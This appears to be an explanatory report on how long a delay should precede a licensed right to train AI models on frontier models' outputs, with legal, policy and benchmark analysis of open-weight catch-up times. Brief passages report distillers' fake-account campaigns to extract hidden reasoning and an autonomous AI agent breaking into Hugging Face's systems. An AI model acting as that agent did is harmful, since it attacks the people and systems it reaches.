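# Setting the lag before frontier AI models may be used to train other models

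## What a delayed right to train on frontier models would be

A delayed training right would be legal permission to train an AI model on the outputs of another company's more capable model once a set time had passed since that model's release. The leading American AI developers forbid such training today. In July 2026, Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler proposed in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that developers sell this permission to approved companies, with access trailing the newest models. Meyer and Buhler did not say how long the lag should be.

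A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text and computer code by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A model makes these predictions using billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can use these closed models only by buying access to them over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek make most of the strongest open-weight models, and many Western startups build on them.

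### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a small company wants a cheap model that can solve arithmetic word problems. It writes 50,000 problems and sends each one to a frontier model through the ordinary paid service. One problem is how long a full 240-litre tank takes to fall to a quarter full if it drains at 8 litres a minute. The teacher's output explains that 60 litres must remain, so 180 litres must drain, which takes 22.5 minutes. The company stores each problem with its answer, which gives it a training set whose answers no person had to write.

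The company then fine-tunes its own model on the set. Fine-tuning is a short second round of training that starts from a model which already handles language. It nudges the weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each word of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the words before it. For a prompt x and an answer made of the words y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the sum

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

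where p is the probability that the student assigns. If all goes well, the student picks up the method (work out how much must drain, divide by the rate) and can apply it to tanks it has never seen.

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Researchers originally trained the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, which carries more information than the single answer the teacher gave (Sokhansanj, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026). Today people also use the word for training on plain prompts and answers, and for using a frontier model as a judge that grades the student's attempts. Distillers particularly want the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide the full trace from customers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum,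 an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some distillers write prompts designed to extract it anyway.

Distilling a model does not give the distiller the teacher's weights. A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it offline, alter it, and keep using that version whatever the developer later decides. A distiller sees only the service's outputs and uses them to train a different model. That model resembles the teacher on the kinds of question the distiller asked but may differ a good deal elsewhere, including in its safety behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student can keep strong coding ability while learning little of its teacher's safety training.

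### Why the ban rests on contract

Developers put the ban in the terms that customers accept when they sign up. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, which calls contract law the "real battleground", notes that most of these terms expressly prohibit automated extraction and large-scale querying. The central clause, as Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2, who builds open models, describes it in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, generally bars customers from using the service to create competing language models. Developers have mostly not enforced it. Before the recent moves against Chinese companies, Lambert could point to only one prominent case of a developer restricting a corporate customer's accounts. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

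Terms of service look like a weak foundation for a ban that matters this much to the companies, but they rely on them because the other branches of law, which Sokhansanj reviews, apply poorly to distillation. Copyright can protect a model's software code, but distillation never copies the code. It protects the model's outputs only where a human contributed enough, because American law does not treat an AI system as an author. Patent law covers particular inventions, and training on a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method. The developers have not claimed that it does.

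Trade-secret law comes closer, but it requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and a model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. The best counter-argument is that a distiller running thousands of coordinated accounts may learn more about a model than any normal customer could. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where it allowed a claim over the mass scraping of online insurance quotes to proceed. Sokhansanj thinks the precedent falls short because that case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more hopeful that extracted capabilities could count as a trade secret in aggregate, though it concedes that this reading of the statute would be novel.

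Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade-secret case would look different if distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they were. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic alleged that distillers were using large volumes of requests to extract that reasoning from its Claude models. If Anthropic is right, it now has a stronger trade-secret argument against those distillers, but not against a paying customer who saves ordinary answers.

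The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as a ban on entering parts of a computer system that one may not access, so a customer who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally does not violate it. A distiller who returns under a false identity after the developer has cut off the account faces more legal risk. The Act can therefore apply to the use of fake accounts, but it mostly does not restrict the training itself.

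Because the ban on training is contractual, it binds only those who agreed to it. A company that trains on an open-weight Chinese model has made no promise to Anthropic, even if that model learned from Claude. Sequoia Capital describes a lawful example in which Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its open-weight model Inkling itself, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning it. A developer can also lift its own ban by contract, so OpenAI could sell training rights tomorrow, at any lag it chose, without a new law. Legislation would be needed only to compel the sale or dictate its terms.

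### The Sequoia proposal

Meyer and Buhler begin with Western dependence on Chinese open models. They cite a count that puts Alibaba's Qwen family at 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, Western products built on them would keep running but would fall behind. Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. The essay also raises the risk of hidden behaviour, since a buyer who has a model's weights still cannot prove that nobody planted a backdoor in them.

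Meyer and Buhler then describe an odd loop. Chinese companies allegedly distil American frontier models without authorisation and publish the results, and American companies lawfully learn from those results, though the terms of service bar them from training directly on each other's models. Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power, they write, and distillation explains only part of the lead. They claim that it shortens the last and most expensive stretch, from a strong base model to a nearly frontier one.

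Their proposed remedy is a market in training rights, meaning permission to train a student model on a closed model's outputs. Frontier developers would sell these rights to verified Western and allied companies, whether or not the buyer planned to publish its student model's weights. Sellers would meter use and charge for it, and there would be audits. Each licence could cover defined capabilities and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber skills, and access could lag behind the frontier so that nobody could clone the newest model. Meanwhile, the authorities and the developers would keep making covert foreign distillation harder. Participation would be voluntary at first. If no market developed, the government could make the sale of training rights a condition of major federal AI contracts, which would bring the scheme somewhat closer to compulsory licensing in patent law.

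The essay thus sets two limits, one by subject and one by time, and relies mostly on the subject limit for security. That division may not work well. General coding skill makes a model useful to a software company, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it also raises the cybersecurity risk when a student model acquires it without the safeguards. A seller who held back everything relevant to hacking would hold back much of what buyers want. If the seller holds back less, the lag also has to provide some of the security, a purpose Meyer and Buhler never gave it.

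Sequoia has a financial interest in the outcome. SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025) reported that Sequoia co-led the $25 million seed round of Reflection AI, a company founded to build advanced AI agents. Reflection still thanks Sequoia among its investors, and now plans to publish the weights of its models. The essay names Reflection first among the Western builders making "incredible progress", and Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reported that the company was worth $25 billion in July without having released a model. An American model that it could lawfully train on would suit Reflection unusually well. Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile published by Sequoia, explains that Reflection expected to sell to governments and regulated businesses and so could not credibly ship a Chinese base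 model.

But Sequoia also invests in closed developers. It had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, according to The Decoder, and it was one of four firms that led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A *paid* right with a delay would give Reflection a teacher model and the closed developers a new source of income, and Sequoia has a stake in Reflection and in those developers. Its position therefore does not quite fit the usual suspicion that an investor in open models wants free access to its rivals' work. This does not make the argument wrong, but the essay's preference for a moderate, priced arrangement is what one would expect from its publisher, so the lag needs some basis other than Sequoia's judgement.

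### Wider access, or stricter enforcement

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, praised the essay and went further. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, also from July 2026, he calls for a law declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use, which would protect developers from copyright lawsuits over their training data. In exchange, the law would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least where the customer is an American company. His proposal includes no lag and no special fee.

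Thompson's case is partly about fairness, since the developers built their models from the open internet without asking. He also argues that distillation is just querying the service and is nearly impossible to stop. He expects frontier developers to survive it because the market for older capabilities trails the frontier by some number of months, which the leaders have spent cutting their cost of running a model of that quality. If he is right, developers need little or no delay to earn their money back. He made this forecast about costs during a shortage of computing power that was holding prices up.

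His law has no exception for dangerous skills either. Thompson takes cyberattacks seriously but concludes that defenders need the best models too. His example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July, its security team found that the safeguards on American frontier models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so the team used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. The case shows why defenders want a capable model on their own machines. It is weaker support for training rights with no delay, because looser safeguards for verified defenders, which Thompson also asks for, would have solved the same problem.

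Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, took a similar position in September. Asked about Chinese distillation, he told CNBC "I would do nothing" and suggested "an American distillation regime". Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) collects these remarks along with a later interview. Tan wants American companies to come in "the front door" and does not defend the use of stolen credentials. In his view, access to intelligence that came from public data should be closer to a public good, and the outcome to fear is that a single company dominates the technology. Unlike Thompson, he also offers regulators a test. They should aim for a balance in which open-weight models are widely available while frontier developers can still charge enough of a premium to stay in business, which he calls a tightrope. A lag is one obvious way to strike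 that balance, because a developer can charge more for a model while no licensed student model can yet match it, though Tan named no period.

The opposing camp wants the ban enforced more strictly, at least against foreigners. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In passages quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he accuses entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. The administration promises to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, draw up best practices and "explore" ways of holding the distillers to account. Kratsios objects on safety as well as commercial grounds. ASIS International quotes him as saying that such campaigns let foreign companies "deliberately strip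 security protocols" from the models they produce. The memorandum does not oppose all distillation, and Kratsios has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of making open models.

On 15 April, Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced a bill on the same subject, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, it would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on American closed models. The department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and the president could freeze their property.

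The part of H.R. 8283 that matters most for a training right is its definition of an attack. Extracting a model's capabilities to train another model counts if the distiller gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit such training. Under the third condition, breaching a private company's contract could trigger national sanctions, but only against foreigners. An American startup that breached the same clause would face nothing worse under the bill than it does now. The bill expressly excludes training that the model's owner has authorised, so training under a paid right would not count as an attack, and the bill is compatible with the Sequoia proposal. Thompson's law would fit less well with the bill, because once Congress had voided the no-distillation clause for some customers, the third condition could not apply to them.

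The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. It does not seem to have become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. A milder bipartisan bill appeared in October, under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop guidance against distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Zhou found that, as of October, the government had put no Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation.

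The IAPS memo argues for sanctions, rather than account closures alone, because the Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because getting caught had almost no consequences. Anthropic described campaigns involving millions of exchanges through thousands of fake accounts, and one of the companies redirected its effort to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That speed is a problem for any delayed right. A licensed American developer would wait months to train on a model that an unlicensed rival starts copying the next day, and every month added to the lag would increase the rival's advantage unless enforcement works.

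Lambert doubts that it will. He expects Chinese companies to carry on regardless, and fears that vague rules would deter the American academics and small companies that rely on distillation and on Chinese weights. Some large companies share part of this worry. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July letter whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Reflection and Y Combinator, calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions. A training right could be one such framework. Like Sequoia, the signatories have an obvious interest in the matter.

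### Choices inside any lag

The release lag, written L, is the time a policy sets between a frontier model's release and the start of training rights to it. The policy has to specify which event counts as the release. Suppose a developer gives a model to selected partners on 1 March, sells it to everyone from 1 June and ships a much improved version under the same name on 1 September. If L is six months, training rights begin on 1 September, 1 December or the following 1 March, depending on the event chosen. A developer that disliked the scheme could also stretch the lag by keeping its model in "preview" for as long as possible. The public waits longer than L for a licensed student model, because the licensee needs time, written S, to train and release it once the teacher is available. If S is three months, the first licensed student arrives nine months after the chosen release date.

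The value of the right also depends on what the licensee gets when the lag ends. The least a developer could offer is final answers alone. Full reasoning traces, the teacher's probabilities, or use of the teacher as a grader would all help more with training. A year-old model with full reasoning traces might be a better teacher than a six-month-old model with none, so a lag can't be judged long or short without knowing what the licensee will get. The right is useless if the developer has retired the old model by the time L runs out, so a policy would have to require developers to keep old models running or to let licensees collect outputs in advance and hold them unused.

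Auditors would also need to know how far down a chain of models the licence applies. Lambert describes a common process in which a company uses a closed model to produce a first batch of data and trains a small specialised model on it, such as one that turns PDFs into clean text. The small model then generates far more data for a third model, which the company trains from scratch. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from the first. The contract would have to settle this, or a company could pass a restricted capability from model to model until nobody could trace its origin.

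Meyer and Buhler would verify the companies that buy training rights, which may be enough when the student model stays on the buyer's own servers. But once a student's weights are public, anyone can download them, including the Chinese companies that verification was meant to exclude, and no developer can recall them. The only protections left are the lag and the list of withheld capabilities, so a policy could reasonably set a longer L for open-weight students than for private ones.

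## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models improve whether or not anyone sells training rights. If a company can download a free model that equals last winter's best closed model, it gains little from permission to train on that closed model. Anyone choosing a lag needs to know how quickly open-weight models catch up. Measurements of the gap from 2026 range from under two months to more than eight, because analysts calculate it differently and test different skills.

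### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measures general ability with a composite score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark, or standard test, would not do. A test hard enough to separate today's best models gives older ones scores near zero, while today's models get almost everything right on the older tests. Epoch instead borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exam questions together. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the two numbers that the index assigns to each benchmark. One is its difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The other is a slope a, which captures how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of capability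 C should then score about

σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict all the recorded scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score as high. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the data that Epoch published in May. GPT-5 scored lower in August 2025, as did GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 that autumn. The first closed model above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

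That answer is much less certain than it looks. The published confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score was at the low end, GPT-5 had already passed it on 7 August 2025, and the gap was 8.4 months. At the high end, there was no gap, because no closed model had yet scored that high. By September, Epoch AI had more test results and a narrower interval of 149.4 to 152.6, with a central score of 151.0. This gives a gap of 5.0 to 8.4 months, with the central estimate still at five. The central estimate is at the bottom of the range because the frontier moves in jumps, with no closed model scoring between GPT-5 Pro at 150.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. The range also leaves out the uncertainty in the closed models' scores.

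Epoch's headline figure of four months is an average over many such comparisons. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was no better. An Epoch analysis from October 2025 found an average gap of three months for the period since January 2023.

Over the same months of 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In Epoch's September data, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data therefore seem to support estimates of both a four-month lag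 and a seven-month lag.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average gap grew to six months.

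The remaining month or so comes from measuring against a straight line, while the frontier moves in steps. No model reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.0 until Gemini 3 Pro was released. But Epoch's fitted trend line passed that score at the end of August 2025, which would put Kimi K2.6 behind by 7.6 months. The conversion is also rough because Epoch refits the whole scale as results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than two points between the May and September data, although the model had not changed.

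Six or seven months is the more useful figure for setting a lag, because a buyer of training rights wants to know whether the closed teacher is still likely to be better than a free model. A rule that treats the two as level when the free model has a 5% chance of winning does not measure this.

### Backward-looking gap and catch-up time

All of these figures are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the best closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. A policy on training rights has to cover today's frontier models, so the relevant figure is the catch-up time, T, from a capability's first appearance in a closed model until an open-weight model matches it.

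The backward-looking gap and the catch-up time would be equal if closed and open-weight models improved smoothly at the same speed. Suppose the closed frontier leads by G points and gains r points a year, while open-weight models gain q points a year. The backward-looking gap is G/r years, the time the frontier took to gain those G points. The catch-up time is G/q years, the time open-weight models still need to gain them.

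Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the open-weight models trailed by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. For open-weight models it was doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would reach the closed models' present level in 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months.

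Other data give a catch-up time much longer than the backward-looking gap. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 found that it scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But the strongest closed model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been released to selected partners in April and scored an estimated 161. Extending the trend for all Chinese models suggested that one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that release, with an uncertainty range of about nine to fourteen months. Extending Moonshot's own trend gave 8.6 months.

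These forecasts may overstate the lag. Later in the year, Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had outscored Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. That index tends to show smaller gaps than Epoch's.

Past catch-up times can be measured directly. Epoch's September data include the release date and central score of every closed reasoning model that set a record, so one can look up the first open-weight model that scored at least as high.

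| Closed model | Release | First open-weight match | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
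| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | none by 1 Sept 2026 | over 5.9 |

The median of the ten completed times is about seven months. The backward-looking gap tends to be shorter because it counts only the newest closed model that an open-weight model has passed. Kimi K3 has three rows because it passed three closed models at once. The oldest had led every open-weight model for almost eight months, but Kimi K3's backward-looking gap on release day was 5.3 months, measured from the newest of the three.

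The median may be somewhat low because it leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro and the two later record-holders, which no open-weight model had matched by September. But the table uses only central scores, and Kimi K3's interval reaches above GPT-5.4 Pro's score, so the two may already have been level.

Mistaking one measure for the other could lead a policymaker to reject a useful lag. If a closed model comes out on 1 January, the lag is four months, and a licensee needs three more months to train and release a student, the student appears on 1 August. Anyone who read Epoch's four-month gap as the catch-up time would expect open-weight models to match the closed model by May, and would call the right to train on it worthless. But if open-weight models take eight months to catch up, the licensee has a teacher better than any open-weight model throughout the training period, and can release its student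 a month before an open-weight model matches the teacher.

### Public tests and private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed similarly to GPT-5 on CAISI's benchmarks, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old.

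CAISI also used item response theory, but in a simpler version where benchmarks differ only in difficulty. It weighted five subject areas equally. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing results and included some whose questions are not public. On three public mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97%, slightly above Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private test of abstract reasoning, the three models scored 46%, 63% and 79% respectively.

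A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar problems or by letting the questions leak into its training data. Both raise the model's score more than its ability. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its four-month figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Another 2026 comparison covered 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and measured how long open-weight models took to match each score a closed model had reached. The delay was roughly eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones.

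Tuning may not explain all of that difference. To keep private questions off a Chinese developer's servers, testers often rent the open-weight model from another company, which may run it with small faults that lower its score. Such faults probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and first reproduced the developer's published score on one science benchmark. DeepSeek may instead have reported the tests on which its model did best, which would mislead readers in much the same way as tuning.

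CAISI found a smaller version of the same discrepancy in July. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model equal in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public software benchmark but 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6's score.

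Artificial Analysis's index consistently gives the shortest gaps. It combines benchmarks using hand-chosen weights, and scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. Kimi K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. As scaling01 concedes, the index may still track everyday usefulness quite well, and many buyers care about little else. A company that wants a cheap coding assistant could reasonably decide that a free model has caught up, even if Epoch and CAISI would disagree.

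The most recent estimates also use Artificial Analysis's scores. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, 177 days behind. Counting back 177 days from that date gives 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so Raschka seems to measure the gap up to the day of writing rather than to the open-weight model's release. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

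### Cyber and other skills

General indexes can hide large differences between skills, and a policymaker may care more about hacking than about mathematics contests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, separately measured how far open-weight models trail in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

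The lower figure comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI has 96 of these tasks and used 70 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The easiest 18 were for technically minded novices, and the hardest 8 were for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

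The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier even at release.

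AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot carry out a long plan, even if it has the necessary hacking skills. That distinction matters little to defenders, who face whole attacks, so the longer figure deserves more attention than AISI gives it. Both figures may slightly overstate the gap, since AISI did not try to adapt its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models.

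CAISI agreed with the lower figure, finding GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported results from a cyber version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, was at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. The methods differ, so this does not show that the gap widened over the summer.

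AISI's comparisons stop at closed models from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them. Kimi K3 was an early test, which the British and American institutes examined together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one benchmark, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. According to ThreatCluster's summary, *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, leading American models achieved the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder judged that the assessment as a whole still fitted AISI's range of four to seven months.

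Kimi K3's other results are just as uneven. It matched the best closed model at writing fast code for AI chips, according to scaling01, but on a set of hard mathematics problems it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, outscored Claude Opus 4 on Epoch's general index, but CAISI found it weaker than Opus 4 on multi-step cyber and software tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of IKEA assembly.

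GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have taken enough of these tests to show how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which dates each open-weight model by the first closed model with an equal score on Artificial Analysis's index. The last row applies the Kimi K2.6 method to Epoch's September data.

| Test | GLM-5.2: months behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro: months behind |
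|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | at most 2 (coding only) | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| CAISI, all skills | about 6 | about 8 |
| CAISI, cyber | about 4 | – |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | just under 7 | over 7 |
| Epoch index | 6.9 | 8.5 |

Test results differ on whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier when it was released. DeepSeek V4 Pro was closer on Artificial Analysis's index, while GLM-5.2 was closer on CAISI's overall measure, Epoch's index and both of AISI's cyber tests.

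### Models that exist before their release

All these calculations start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Selected partners got it on 7 April. On 9 June, the public got Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. An analyst could measure the lag from any of these dates, which span three and a half months.

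Delays like this go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after it finished training the model, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some models may never be released. Epoch warns that its index could understate the true gap because leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons.

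The months a developer has a model before releasing it matter a great deal in a race between countries, but less for a right to train on that model. If the lag starts at the model's release, catch-up time should be measured from the same day, so those earlier months don't affect the comparison. They would matter if a developer could start the lag earlier, for example by releasing the model to a few partners.

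Open-weight models can be available through a developer's own service before their weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Willison reported that the weights were promised for 4 November. Such a model is closed until its weights are released, so analysts who date it from its first appearance underestimate the catch-up time by a week or more.

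### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. They distinguish three eras, according to whether progress came from larger models, from reasoning, or from agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era, they chose benchmarks that people took seriously at the time, scored the leading models, scaled the scores so that the best result on each benchmark was 100, and averaged them. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

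In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its lead over open-weight models for nearly 17 months, until Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the second, o1-preview led for 8.5 months, until an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it in May 2025. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the agent era, after 4.8 months.

Unlike most of the others, this approach has the advantage of measuring catch-up time directly. But the finding that catch-up time halved depends on three cases and on which model opens each era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 to open the third era because users found it the first reliable agent, though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so with that pair catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. Catch-up time did not halve in Epoch's data either, where open-weight models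 took 8.0 months to match GPT-5 and 7.9 to match Gemini 3 Pro.

It is also unclear whether open-weight models that match frontier models on these benchmarks are as useful in practice. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the third-era tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

A June forecast shows the danger of extending such trends. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's index and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, had not taken the forecast very seriously. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from the same source and found that the average gap had stayed just under five months, with much of the apparent progress coming from coding.

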